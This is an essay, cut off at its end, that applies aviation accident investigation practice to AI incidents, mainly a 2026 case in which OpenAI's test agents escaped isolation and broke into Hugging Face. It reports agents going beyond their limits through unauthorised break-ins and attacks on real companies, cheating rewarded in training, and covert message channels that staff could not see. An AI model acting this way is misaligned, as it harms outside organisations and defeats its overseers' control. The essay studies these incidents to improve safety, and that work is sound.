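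### "Pilot error" and "misalignment"

During the Second World War, pilots of some American aircraft kept retracting the landing gear after touchdown when they meant to raise the flaps. The psychologist Alphonse Chapanis noticed that the two controls looked alike and were close together. He proposed giving them knobs of different shapes, so that pilots could tell them apart by touch. In 1947 Paul Fitts and Richard Jones, psychologists working for the US military, analysed 460 "pilot errors" in the use of aircraft controls. About half involved confusing one control with another.

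"Pilot error" accurately described these events but did not explain them. The term implied that pilots needed to be more careful, but changing the shape of a knob worked better.

"The model was misaligned" can end an investigation too early. The phrase adds little beyond the fact that the model did something its developer did not want. An investigator still has to find out what in the model's training made the behaviour likely, what in the situation triggered it, and why no safeguard stopped it.

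The comparison has a limit. An airline does not create its pilots' minds, whereas a developer trains its models. A finding of misalignment therefore points towards the developer's own work, and OpenAI did look there. It reviewed millions of runs and found several patterns in the training behind the main model:

- Agents sometimes received rewards for cheating. One agent had the task of recreating a piece of software without seeing the original, found a way to copy it and was rewarded for the result.
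- Over part of one training run, agents increasingly probed systems outside their tasks.
- Agents had learned in rare cases to communicate through improvised channels. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant in one run, but the more serious kind, such as sharing data that agents were not meant to share, rose sharply.

OpenAI has therefore gone well beyond the label. An investigation might still make the mistake of stopping at training. A model with the same tendencies could not have reached Hugging Face from a properly sealed environment. A focus on training would also leave unexplained why an alert two weeks earlier failed to stop the test.

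### Testing whether training caused a behaviour

OpenAI's evidence about training is suggestive, but it comes from patterns over time. Cheating and probing may have risen because the company rewarded them, or because the model was becoming more capable and would have found more shortcuts anyway. OpenAI's report does not describe an experiment that separates these explanations.

The most direct experiment is to train the model again without the suspected element. This applies Annex 13's definition of a contributing factor directly, which investigators can rarely do for a pilot. For the Hugging Face incident, the steps could be:

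1. Start from a copy of the model saved before the suspected training began.
2. Train one version as before, and another with the rewarded cheating removed or penalised. Keep everything else the same.
3. Repeat both several times, because two training runs can differ by chance.
4. Give all the resulting models the same test tasks in a sealed environment, with each run isolated from the others.
5. Compare how often each group tries to break into systems outside its task.

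If the rate clearly falls in the second group, rewarded cheating was a contributing factor. If the rate stays the same, investigators can rule out rewarded cheating, which is also a useful finding.

The number of test runs needed depends on how common the behaviour is. By a standard calculation (a 5 per cent significance level and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect), researchers would need about 200 runs per group to detect a fall in its rate from 20 to 10 per cent, and about 2,300 per group to detect a fall from 2 to 1 per cent.

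For the 2025 paper *Emergent Misalignment*, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples whose answers contained security flaws and did not mention them. On eight selected questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time, including some in favour of AI controlling humans, while the original GPT-4o gave none.

The researchers also trained two comparison models. One learned from secure code. The other learned from the same flawed code, but in its examples the user asked for insecure code for a class on computer security. Neither showed anything like the same effect. Only the reason for writing the code had changed in the second comparison, so the flawed code alone was not enough to cause the misaligned answers.

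Later that year, researchers at Anthropic ran an experiment closer to OpenAI's case (*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*). They trained a model on coding tasks in which it could cheat. It learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in other ways, such as sabotaging code. When they trained it with instructions that presented cheating as acceptable, it still cheated, but the other misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 per cent. These results make it plausible that rewarded cheating contributed to the break-ins, but they do not establish it, because the models and the training were different.

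Repeating much of a frontier model's training could be very expensive, and in this case it would deliberately recreate a model that had broken into another company's systems. Developers could start with a smaller model or a short section of the training. They can also test the model's instructions without retraining, much as Anthropic did when it removed lines from Claude Code's instructions. OpenAI's hundredfold result came from this kind of test. If the result holds for the main model, the missing product instructions and software were a contributing factor, whatever happened in training.

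### An illustrative statement for the Hugging Face incident

The published facts are enough to draft a statement in the NTSB's format:

> **This statement is an illustration, and no investigating authority has issued it.** The probable cause of the Hugging Face incident was OpenAI's failure to keep agents under test isolated from the internet. The company ran cyber tests with some safeguards switched off, in an environment where a shared software store gave agents a way out. It let the tests continue after investigating an alert on 27 June, and resumed them on 7 July after agents had taken control of the store. The agents' actions outside their assigned tasks, including their use of exposed credentials to break into Hugging Face's systems, were also a cause. Four other factors contributed. Information was poorly shared within OpenAI, where the leaders responding to the July outage did not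 know about the agents' message board, although another team had seen signs of it in May. Monitoring did not lead staff to stop the tests before the intrusion. Agents were given tasks that no model had solved, which probably encouraged them to use the message board. The software store had previously unknown flaws, and Hugging Face's systems had weaknesses. Training that rewarded some forms of cheating may also have contributed, but the published evidence does not establish this.

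The draft puts containment first because the evidence for it is strongest. Without a route to the internet, the agents could not have reached Hugging Face, no matter how OpenAI had trained them. The draft does not state the agents' motive, because OpenAI's account of it differs from that of METR and Redwood.

The decisions of 27 June and 7 July are the most open to dispute. OpenAI has not published the reasons for either, and on 27 June the activity that responders had linked to the test was inside the company's own systems. An investigator following Dekker would interview the on-call staff to find out what they could see and which instructions they were following. If they had no clear rule for stopping a test, the missing rule would belong in the statement instead of their decision. If OpenAI ran the retraining experiment and break-ins almost disappeared, a board would also have good reason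 to name the training alongside containment in the first sentence of the statement.

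## Safety recommendations and their follow-up

A safety recommendation is a proposal for preventing a recurrence, which an investigating body makes to a named recipient. The recipient can refuse it. Two other responses to an accident are easy to confuse with a recommendation:

- **A corrective action** is a change that an organisation makes to its own work. In May 2025 a light rail vehicle in Norristown, Pennsylvania, failed to stop at the end of the line and hit a barrier. While the NTSB was still investigating, the operator cut the speed limit on the approach to such stations from 15 to 5 miles per hour.
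- **A regulator's order** is binding. After the panel blew out of the Alaska Airlines aircraft in 2024, the FAA ordered airlines to ground similar Boeing 737s until they had inspected them.

Investigators often prefer a voluntary corrective action to a recommendation because it comes sooner. According to ICAO's manual, some authorities see a formal recommendation as a sign that less formal persuasion has failed. The NTSB counted 356 of these voluntary "safety actions" in 2025, 84 per cent more than in 2024.

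### What a recommendation contains

ICAO considers a recommendation justified when investigators have found an underlying factor that carries a high risk and the existing defences against it are inadequate. A well-formed recommendation has four elements:

- **The finding it answers.** Recipients tend to give a recommendation low priority if it does not rest on a finding or a cause.
- **One main recipient**, with the authority to act. If there are several, each may leave the work to the others.
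- **An action** that the recipient can realistically take.
- **A result that others can check.**

After the Washington collision, the NTSB issued A-26-54 as one of its recommendations, in response to the finding about missing alcohol tests and late drug tests. It recommended that the Department of Transportation require the FAA to demonstrate, at least once a year, that every air traffic facility can test staff within two hours for alcohol and four hours for drugs. The NTSB addressed the recommendation to the department because the FAA is part of it, and an auditor can measure compliance against the time limits.

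ICAO also warns investigators not to be too prescriptive, since the recipient often knows best how to reduce a risk, and not to make so many recommendations that they dilute one another. The NTSB risked both problems after the Washington collision, when it made 50 recommendations, several of which call for a particular technology.

### From the first warning to a closed recommendation

Follow-up has five main steps:

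1. **Urgent recommendations.** Investigators do not have to wait for the final report. Annex 13 requires them to recommend prompt preventive action at any stage if they consider it necessary. The NTSB issued 14 urgent recommendations in 2025.
2. **The reply.** Under Annex 13, a state that receives a recommendation has 90 days to report what it has done or is considering, or why it will do nothing. US law gives the Secretary of Transportation the same 90 days to accept the recommendation, accept part of it or refuse, with a timetable or reasons. The law does not cover the Army or private companies, so the NTSB can only ask them to reply.
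3. **The assessment.** The NTSB compares the reply with what it recommended and gives the recommendation a status label.
4. **Further pressure.** If the reply is inadequate, ICAO suggests that investigators explain why, ask for more information, or reissue the recommendation with better evidence. NTSB staff analysed 132 replies in 2025 and made 138 follow-up calls and emails.
5. **Closure.** The NTSB closes the recommendation when the recipient has done enough, or when further pressure seems pointless.

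Anyone can look up a recommendation and its status in CAROL, the NTSB's public database. These are the most important labels:

| Status | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Open – Acceptable Response | The recipient is doing what the NTSB recommended, or has a suitable plan, but has not finished |
| Open – Unacceptable Response | The recipient disagrees, offers an inadequate alternative or is taking too long |
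| Closed – Acceptable Action | The recipient has done what the NTSB recommended |
| Closed – Unacceptable Action | The recipient has not done it, and the NTSB no longer expects it to |

A closed recommendation may concern a hazard that still exists. In 2021 the NTSB recommended that the FAA alert its inspectors to guidance on the risks of major changes at an airline, such as a merger. The FAA replied that it had already told all its staff about the accident behind the recommendation in a daily bulletin, and considered the matter complete. The NTSB pointed out that the bulletin predated the recommendation and did not emphasise the guidance. In 2025 it closed the recommendation and classified the FAA's response as unacceptable.

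### What the acceptance figures measure

The NTSB closed 125 recommendations in 2025, 113 of them (90 per cent) with acceptable action. That percentage overstates how cooperative recipients are, because it excludes open recommendations, and one that a recipient resists can stay open for years. At the end of 2025, the NTSB considered the response unacceptable on 197 open recommendations to the Coast Guard and the agencies of the Department of Transportation, including 62 to the road safety regulator NHTSA and 60 to the FAA. The NTSB closed 15 FAA recommendations during the year, nine of them with acceptable action.

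The number of recommendations closed with acceptable action also varies from year to year, and the 2025 figure was below the 2021 to 2025 average of 188. An AI developer could give a similarly flattering picture by reporting only the share of its closed items that were successful, so a useful status report would also list the open items and how long each has been open.

### What happened to the Washington recommendations

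The NTSB issued two urgent recommendations in March 2025 after finding that the design of the airspace posed an "intolerable risk", and it reports that the Secretary of Transportation acted immediately. WTOP (2026) reported that by July 2026 the FAA and the Army had agreed to close a helicopter route near the airport and to suspend visual separation.

Progress on the 50 recommendations in the final report was slower. On 17 February 2026 the NTSB (2026) sent them to six recipients in letters that number each recommendation and cite the supporting section of the report. The NTSB asked for replies within 90 days, by 18 May. At a hearing that month, Senator Tammy Duckworth said the NTSB had signed off on only two actions, according to AIN (2026), an aviation news service. Some recipients had made plans, including the Department of Transportation's inspector general, who, The Air Current reported,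 intended to begin an audit of the FAA by September.

In September the NTSB rated 11 of the FAA's 33 responses to its safety recommendations unacceptable (Shepardson, 2026, *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are ‘unacceptable’*). On other matters, the FAA had finished reviewing helicopter routes in four cities, was reviewing them in six major cities and had issued a directive to keep helicopters and airplanes apart. Even if the NTSB rated the other 22 responses acceptable, the FAA may not have finished the work, because the NTSB also gives that rating to suitable plans.

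The main dispute was over ADS-B In, equipment that shows pilots the position of nearby aircraft. Aircraft in busy airspace must already broadcast their own position through ADS-B Out, but they do not have to carry ADS-B In. The NTSB recommended that the FAA require both, with an audible alert for pilots. Homendy told Reuters that the system could have warned the jet's crew 59 seconds before the collision and the helicopter's crew 48 seconds before. FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford said in July that the agency could act without Congress but would prefer direction from lawmakers.

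Congress had two competing bills:

- **The ROTOR Act** would require ADS-B In. The Senate passed it unanimously in December 2025. In the House, it fell one vote short of the two-thirds majority it needed under a fast-track procedure.
- **The ALERT Act** was the House's broader bill, intended to address all 50 recommendations. In a letter of 26 February 2026, Homendy, Graham and colleagues (2026) told House committee leaders that the NTSB could not support the bill as introduced. Among other gaps, it did not fully implement the recommendation on ADS-B In.

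The NTSB (2026) published a side-by-side comparison of the ALERT Act and its recommendations on the day of the letter. House leaders then revised the bill with the agency's help. The NTSB concluded in its *Statement from the National Transportation Safety Board* (2026) that the actions in the March version, once agencies had completed them, would address its recommendations. The House passed the bill in April by 396 to 10. The recommendations were worded precisely enough for the NTSB to show lawmakers what the first version lacked.

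The House and Senate still had to agree on a single text. On 27 July Homendy complained that Congress had left for its August recess without acting on a final bill, and that the country was "no closer" to addressing many of the serious safety gaps. On 17 November the leaders of the two chambers' transport committees announced an agreement in principle on civil aviation, including ADS-B In (Walsh, 2026, *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate*). They had not settled the rules for military aircraft, although the helicopter in the collision belonged to the Army. Senator Ted Cruz believed Congress could pass the bill before the end of the year (Funk, 2026, *Congress agrees on civilian plane locator mandate*).

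Even then, the FAA would have to enforce the requirement and aircraft owners would have to install the equipment before the NTSB could close the recommendation as acceptable. Follow-up let the public see who was delaying which measure and why, but it could not force anyone to act.

### OpenAI's plan of action

The plan of action in OpenAI's August 2026 report has 34 numbered items in four areas:

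| Area | Items | Named owner | Completion date | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security of research systems | 14 | None | None | No numerical targets |
| Monitoring of agents' reasoning and actions | 3 | None | None | Coverage of all work in which a model can use tools, and 30-minute targets for notifying staff and pausing activity |
| Alignment | 13 | None | None | Thresholds for intervening in training, without values |
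| Incident response | 4 | None, but OpenAI will specify which teams must take part | None | Severity levels that OpenAI has yet to define |

The monitoring targets are the most useful part for checking progress. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting concerning activity. For the most severe alerts, it pages staff at any hour and expects them to pause the activity if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

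It is harder to tell which of the other measures were in place when OpenAI published the plan. OpenAI lists many of them under "Changes made", but often describes them as things it "is developing" or "is establishing". For example, it was still developing a tool for quickly stopping tests across the company. The plan lists this tool under both security and monitoring, so there are fewer than 34 separate measures.

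In the incident response items, OpenAI rightly intends to clarify who can pause a test, isolate systems, notify affected parties and approve a restart. Clear answers might have changed what happened after the 27 June alert or before cyber testing resumed on 7 July. But the plan describes a protocol that OpenAI had not yet finished, so readers cannot judge whether it would have made a difference.

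OpenAI says the repairs have gone through its internal safety governance, which includes an advisory group of staff and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The plan does not commit the company to a public progress report or set a date for one. No public body has the job of tracking an AI developer's replies, so outsiders depend on what OpenAI chooses to publish later.

Every item in the plan is for OpenAI itself to carry out, so in aviation terms these are corrective actions rather than safety recommendations. OpenAI can complete all of them without persuading anyone else, whereas the NTSB could not make the FAA require ADS-B In. But the plan leaves out hazards that other organisations are better placed to reduce.

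An outside investigator would probably have written to some of those organisations. JFrog, which makes the software that OpenAI used for its shared store, could check whether other customers face similar risks. OpenAI had reported a flaw to JFrog on 6 July, but a private report does not let the public follow what happened next. ExploitGym could identify tasks that may be impossible. Other frontier developers could check whether their test environments have the same weaknesses, and governments could decide whether to require developers to report such incidents. OpenAI says the lessons extend to the whole AI industry, but the plan contains no recommendations for other organisations.

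### One item rewritten as a recommendation

OpenAI's rule for pausing after a severe alert is a good candidate for rewriting, because it already has a time limit. It also has a gap. Under the new rule, staff might still treat an alert as false once they know that a test caused it, and let the test continue as they did on 27 June. A recommendation in the NTSB's form could close that gap:

> **This recommendation is an illustration, and no investigating authority has issued it.** To OpenAI: Develop and implement a procedure that requires staff to pause a test within 30 minutes of a severe alert, unless they establish that no agent has gone beyond its permitted limits. Tracing the activity to a test is not sufficient reason to continue. Require a designated manager outside the testing team to approve any restart in writing. Exercise the procedure at least every three months, including at weekends,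 and publish a summary of the results. (Recommendation 1) (See the analysis of the 27 June alert and the 7 July restart.)

The recommendation would rest on a finding about the response to the 27 June alert. It specifies what the procedure must achieve but lets OpenAI choose the software and staffing. OpenAI would have 90 days to accept it, propose an alternative or explain a refusal. For example, OpenAI might object that 30 minutes is too short for a complex test, and investigators could judge whether a longer limit would be safe.

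### The hazard log

A recommendation deals with one event, but the hazard behind it may last as long as the company does that kind of work. Organisations with a safety management system therefore keep a hazard log, a maintained list of known hazards with the causes, controls, owner and status of each. The illustrative recommendation could create this entry:

| Field | Illustrative entry |
|---|---|
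| Hazard | A test continues after an agent has gone beyond its permitted limits |
| Possible causes | Staff treat an alert as harmless because a test explains it; teams do not share earlier warnings; nobody has clear authority to stop or restart a test |
| Controls | The 30-minute pause rule; written approval for restarts; an automatic stop if nobody responds |
| Owner | The head of incident response (a role chosen for this example) |
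| Status | Open, with the automatic stop still in development |
| Evidence for closing the recommendation | Four quarterly exercises in a row that meet the time limit, at least one of them unannounced and at a weekend; written approval for every restart in that period; a check of both by someone outside the testing team |

The last row makes it harder to close the item on weak evidence, as the FAA tried to do with its bulletin. A written procedure would not be enough, because staff might still not follow it at three in the morning. The exercise is on a weekend because all three alerts in OpenAI's account came on a Saturday or Sunday.

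The hazard should stay in the log after the recommendation is closed. The owner would mark the hazard as controlled and review it at set intervals, or sooner if an exercise fails, a more capable model arrives or the test environment changes. If another incident happens, investigators can use the log to see whether the company missed the hazard, or knew about it and relied on a control that failed.

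### Lawsuits and exposed weaknesses

A developer's lawyers could reasonably object to publishing commitments with deadlines. If the company misses a deadline and a similar incident follows, an injured party could cite the commitment as evidence that the company knew about the danger and did too little. US federal rules of evidence generally prevent plaintiffs from using safety improvements made after an injury to prove negligence, but they protect a company much less if it announced an improvement and had not made it before the next injury.

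Aviation's 90-day rule suggests a way to reduce this risk, because it sets a deadline only for a reply. The recipient may answer that it needs more time, prefers another solution or will do nothing. A developer could likewise promise to report on each item by a certain date without promising to finish it by then, and could publicly revise a target and explain why. Some legal risk would remain, but keeping the plan private would not remove it, because a court can order a company to hand over internal records that show it knew about a hazard.

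The security objection is stronger for some items than for others. A public list of unrepaired flaws would help attackers, so a developer should keep the details of most of the 14 security items confidential until it has fixed them. It could still publish how many are open, how long they have been open and whether an outside reviewer has checked the closed ones. Incident-response items need little of this caution, because an attacker gains almost nothing from learning which manager approves a restart or when the company will next test its pause rule.

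## Independence of the investigators

An investigator can be independent in one way and dependent in another. A company might let outsiders write whatever they like, for example, but show them only half the evidence. Four questions help to separate these cases:

- **Opening:** Who decides that there will be an investigation?
- **Scope:** Who decides which events, dates and questions it covers?
- **Access:** Who decides what evidence the investigators see?
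- **Text:** Who decides what the published report contains?

In aviation, the law gives most of these decisions to a public authority. After an AI incident, the developer usually makes them.

### Annex 13 and the separation of the NTSB

Annex 13 requires each state to have an investigation authority that is independent of its aviation authorities and of any other body that could interfere. The investigation authority must have unrestricted control over how it conducts an investigation. The main concern is that the regulator may have contributed to the accident, since it approves aircraft designs, licenses pilots and sometimes runs air traffic control. If it also investigated accidents, it would often be judging its own work.

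When Congress set up the NTSB in 1967, it placed the board inside the new Department of Transportation, which also contained the FAA. The board made its own decisions but relied on the department for money and administrative support. The Independent Safety Board Act of 1974 removed the NTSB from the department, effective 1 April 1975. Congress reasoned that the board's work would require it to criticise other agencies and their officials, and that no agency could do this properly unless it was "totally separate and independent" from the rest.

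The NTSB had already disagreed with the FAA over a serious hazard, the cargo door of the DC-10. In June 1972 a door came open in flight on an American Airlines DC-10 near Windsor, Ontario, and the NTSB recommended changes to the aircraft. The FAA did not order them and left the manufacturer to deal with the door through voluntary repairs. In March 1974 a cargo door failed on a Turkish Airlines DC-10 near Paris, and all 346 people on board died.

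Leaving the Department of Transportation protected the NTSB from the agencies it investigates, but the board is still exposed to some political pressure. Congress sets its budget, and the president nominates its five members, subject to the Senate's approval. In May 2025 President Donald Trump removed the vice chairman, Alvin Brown, before his term ended, and Brown challenged the dismissal in court.

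### The party system

The NTSB has only about 400 staff and cannot employ an expert on every aircraft, engine and control system. It therefore relies on experts from the parties, the organisations whose products, employees or activities were involved in the accident. The FAA takes part by law. The NTSB chooses the other parties, and no company has a right to be chosen. Parties cannot send lawyers, insurers or anyone who represents people claiming damages.

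The system separates collecting facts from interpreting them:

1. The NTSB forms groups to study subjects such as the engines, the structure or the crew's performance. A member of its staff leads each group, and the parties' experts work under that person.
2. The groups collect evidence, and the parties help to check that the factual record is accurate.
3. NTSB staff write the analysis without the parties.
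4. Each party can submit its own proposed findings, and the NTSB puts these in the public docket.
5. The board's members decide on the findings and the probable cause. US law specifically bars the Secretary of Transportation, whose department includes the FAA, from taking part in determining the cause.

The NTSB can punish a party that breaks its rules. In 2018 it removed Tesla from an investigation into a fatal crash in Mountain View, California, after the company published information about the case. In June 2024 it cut off Boeing's access to investigative information about the panel that blew off an Alaska Airlines jet, because Boeing had discussed the investigation with reporters. Boeing remained a party but could not question other participants at the hearing.

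RAND's 2000 study *Safety in the Skies* criticised the NTSB's party system. The companies best placed to help an investigation are often the ones that victims' families will sue, which gives them a reason to steer investigators away from their own mistakes. Even if they do not, the public may distrust the result. RAND thought the risk was greatest in complex accidents, where NTSB staff might lack the knowledge to challenge a manufacturer's engineers. It advised the NTSB to make more use of experts with no stake in the outcome, such as those at universities and government laboratories, but did not propose abolishing the party system.

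The NTSB defends the party system on practical grounds. A manufacturer knows its aircraft better than anyone else does, and a company that helps to find a fault can start fixing it before the final report. The parties also have reason to check each other's claims because their interests conflict. For example, a manufacturer may suspect the pilots, while the pilots' union suspects the aircraft.

USAir flight 427, a Boeing 737, crashed near Pittsburgh in 1994, killing all 132 people on board. To investigate the crash, the NTSB needed both Boeing's expertise and independence from the company. A Boeing engineer studying test data discovered that a jammed valve could make the rudder move the opposite way to the pilots' command. Boeing nevertheless argued that the evidence did not show this had happened on flight 427, and suggested that the crew might have moved the rudder. The NTSB rejected Boeing's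 explanation and concluded in 1999 that the rudder had most likely reversed.

An AI investigation could divide the work in the same way. OpenAI's engineers would explain the test environment, retrieve logs and check facts, while people outside the company would write the analysis. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI wrote the only report that covers its own decisions in any detail.

### Comments on the draft and trade secrets

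An investigator can let an interested company comment on a draft without losing control of the text. Annex 13 allows up to sixty days for comments. The investigating state may have to append a dissenting comment, but it still decides what the report concludes.

Investigating states do not always append other states' comments to their final reports. In December 2022 Ethiopia published its final report on the 2019 crash of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, a Boeing 737 MAX. The NTSB, which took part because Boeing designed the aircraft in the United States, thought the report did not adequately examine the crew's performance. It complained that Ethiopia had not appended its comments and published them on its own website, so readers could compare them with Ethiopia's report.

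Trade secrets need protection because a manufacturer may have to show investigators designs that its competitors would like to see. US law generally bars the NTSB from publishing trade secrets it obtains in an investigation. One exception allows publication to protect health and safety. The board must first notify the company and let it object, in writing or in a closed session, unless the delay would endanger health or safety. The board decides whether the public needs the information, even if the company objects.

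### METR and Redwood's terms at OpenAI

METR reached its agreement with OpenAI on 29 July 2026, one day after publishing a proposal for investigating such incidents. The table compares METR and Redwood's position with the NTSB's.

| Question | NTSB | METR and Redwood |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | Congress requires an investigation | OpenAI invited them |
| Scope | The NTSB decides | OpenAI set the dates, and the two sides agreed seven questions |
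| Access | The NTSB leads the collection of evidence | OpenAI supplied data and could refuse requests |
| Text | The board votes on the report | The investigators wrote it, and OpenAI could remove non-public information |

METR took no fee, in line with its usual policy, but OpenAI supplied the roughly $400,000 worth of AI processing that the investigators used. OpenAI influenced the investigation mainly through the scope, the data and the right to redact.

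OpenAI said it started the period on 26 June because a model first gained administrator rights over the shared software store that day, and ended it on 13 July, the date of the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face. These dates are reasonable for a study of the intrusion, but the investigators could not check whether a model had gained those rights before 26 June, and agents broke into more of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The agreement also barred the investigators from examining whether agents had used the message board to attack anyone besides Hugging Face.

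The larger restriction was on subject matter. METR and Redwood could learn a great deal about the agents, but the agreement did not cover OpenAI's safeguards, its internal investigation or its planned repairs. An aviation inquiry with a similar scope would examine the pilots' decisions but not the airline's training or the regulator's oversight.

Access improved during the investigation. OpenAI first supplied about 80 transcripts that it had selected, then about 200 more. On 3 August the investigators asked for fuller data but offered to continue without it if they could describe the gap in their report. OpenAI chose to continue without the fuller data because reconstructing everything would take much longer.

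During the second visit, METR and Redwood tested how complete the data was. They randomly sampled 100 messages from the agents' message board and found that 15 concerned the attack on Hugging Face. They could trace only three of the 15 to an agent in their transcripts, though a more detailed search by OpenAI later traced six. OpenAI then repeated the test on about 300 relevant messages and estimated that the transcripts contained roughly 30 per cent of the activity. It invited the investigators back and gave them a much fuller set of transcripts.

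OpenAI deserves credit for checking a result that showed its data to be inadequate, and for supplying more data. But the investigators had no power to require it to do so, and if OpenAI had refused, they could only have warned readers that most of the activity was missing.

The investigators also shared control of the text with OpenAI. They began their draft on OpenAI's premises, and OpenAI sent the unfinished document to their outside accounts. The company responded to successive drafts four times between 2 and 24 August. The investigators corrected errors and also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone.

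OpenAI could remove any non-public information except a general description of the scope and terms. It limited verbatim extracts to thirty, withheld details of the main model's training, and removed part of a method for estimating how much activity was missing. The two sides tried to agree on wording for each important redaction. According to a statement on the cover, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions apart from the redactions noted in the report.

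That statement is valuable because it shows readers where important evidence is missing, but it does not cover changes of emphasis or tone. Under Annex 13, readers can see some unresolved disagreements. OpenAI's comments and the earlier drafts remain private, so readers cannot tell whether an edit corrected an unfair sentence or weakened a fair one.

### Whether the investigators were too dependent

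METR and Redwood disclose in a footnote that METR relies on good working relationships with AI companies, and that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents. They acknowledge that these considerations "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, but they stand by their substantive claims and conclusions.

The footnote does not identify the judgement calls, so readers cannot assess how much they mattered. An NTSB investigator may also want to keep a manufacturer cooperative, but the NTSB does not need the manufacturer's invitation to investigate the next accident.

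Critics of the arrangement have argued that the report should not count as independent. They say that OpenAI gained the publicity of an outside investigation without the scrutiny, and that METR and Redwood depend on OpenAI's goodwill for access to future incidents. These critics object mainly to OpenAI's terms and can still think that the investigators did good work.

METR and Redwood called the exercise an "excellent precedent" for several reasons. OpenAI brought them in while its own investigation was still under way, and they considered such early access by outsiders especially valuable. OpenAI's researchers answered their questions, and the company supplied more data when they asked. It also shared more than a thousand transcripts that it attested were unredacted, and the investigators noticed no sign that it had removed anything.

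The free AI processing seems a weaker reason for concern than the dependence on access. METR announced on 14 August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, and the $400,000 of processing is less than 1 per cent of that. AI companies also provide METR with access and tokens for evaluations, research and engineering. METR could replace some of this support with donations, but it cannot buy another developer's records of the Hugging Face incident.

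Some evidence suggests that the report did not damage METR's relationship with OpenAI. In October, METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood tested OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses. A critic could see the exercise as proof that METR has a lot to lose by offending OpenAI, but it also suggests that OpenAI will tolerate some unwelcome findings.

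The investigation is therefore a better precedent for access to evidence than for the scope or text of a report. Three outsiders saw evidence that no public authority had obtained for them, and they published conclusions about the agents' motives that differ from OpenAI's. A future developer could invite outsiders and share data in the same way without excluding its own decisions from the investigation.

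### METR's proposal of July 2026

METR had proposed a broader investigation than the one it carried out. According to The Decoder, METR wants developers to keep systematic records of incidents in which agents act against their developers' or users' intentions, and to investigate the worst ones in depth. Ideally, independent researchers would lead these investigations, or at least review them thoroughly. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026 had already documented 44 such incidents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, so the proposal addresses a recurring problem.

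The proposal has two groups of questions. One is about the behaviour itself and largely overlaps with the questions agreed with OpenAI, but it also includes which safeguards were active and whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances.

Investigators would also ask about the origin of the behaviour, including whether particular training runs had reinforced it, whether it emerged suddenly, and whether the developer's planned changes would address the cause.

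The agreement with OpenAI left out the question about more harmful behaviour, all the questions about origins and a question about whether the incident was part of a broader pattern. The answers would have helped to test OpenAI's description of the incident as a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", because investigators cannot establish how rare an event was if they may look only at that event.

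METR also listed the access that investigators would need. The table shows how much of it they had at OpenAI.

| Access that METR proposed | Access at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | They could use GPT-5.6 Sol but not the main model |
| Read complete transcripts, or use the original environments | They read about 1,300 transcripts, many with small gaps |
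| Interview staff | They spoke in some depth with nine researchers |
| Use AI to search training data for similar behaviour | Training was outside the scope |

METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests that a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner. METR's six days at OpenAI fit the description of a narrower investigation. OpenAI has not announced a fuller one by METR to follow.

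The proposal also covers how investigators should share their findings. Since then, METR has accepted that companies may remove confidential information, but has sought the right to tell readers when they do. Under a policy it published in October 2026, it also discloses whether any finding depends significantly on the removed material. Readers can then tell which conclusions have published evidence and which rest mainly on METR's judgement.

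### Anthropic's assessment of four incidents

Anthropic disclosed its own incidents on 30 July. It had scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases in which versions of its Claude model had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The models' instructions had described an environment without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

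While preparing transcripts for METR in August, Anthropic found that its scan had missed some tests with internet access. Those tests included a fourth incident, from January 2026. The need to assemble evidence for an outsider had exposed a gap in the company's search before METR analysed anything.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan selected 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The review found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. Anthropic published the results in September, along with an assessment of how the models had behaved:

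| Model | What happened | Anthropic's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | It published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, and entered a security company's database | The most worrying case, because the model dismissed strong evidence that the systems were real |
| An internal research model | It broke into other organisations' accounts, then stopped when it realised they were real | It had misread earlier evidence, and stopping may have been luck |
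| Claude Opus 4.7 | In four runs, it attacked a real company that had the same name as the test's fictional target | It knew the company was real but did not check whether it had permission |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It broke into other organisations' systems | No more severe than the other three, on a preliminary assessment |

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures. It thought the models had attacked real systems because they believed the systems were simulated, as they repeatedly wrote in their reasoning. By September it had concluded that this reasoning was biased. The models tended to interpret evidence in ways that let them continue, and were willing to risk harm to finish a task. Anthropic wrote that it should not have based such strong claims on the models' own statements.

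The company changed its mind partly because of experiments that METR and Redwood could not run on OpenAI's main model. Anthropic restarted its models from points within the original transcripts and changed the evidence they saw. Clearer evidence that the systems were real had little effect on Mythos 5, which stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 became much less likely to attack when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

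Anthropic also recreated parts of the incidents to test newer models. In one test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of runs, while Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30 per cent. The company cautions that the newer models acted only after stating that the environment was simulated. They were right, so the results may not show how the models would behave on real systems.

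Anthropic searched its models' training for the origin of the biased reasoning but found no single root cause. The behaviour had become less common across successive released models, and it did not increase during the training runs Anthropic examined. Adding more alignment exercises to training reduced the behaviour, which may explain some of the decline across models.

This assessment is franker and more detailed than most that developers publish. Anthropic released the full transcript of the Mythos 5 incident, so outsiders can check its interpretation. But the company chose the experiments and judged the results itself. The assessment also excludes an incident that the UK AI Security Institute reported from its own tests of Mythos 5. Anthropic plans to examine that incident separately.

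### METR's agreement with Anthropic

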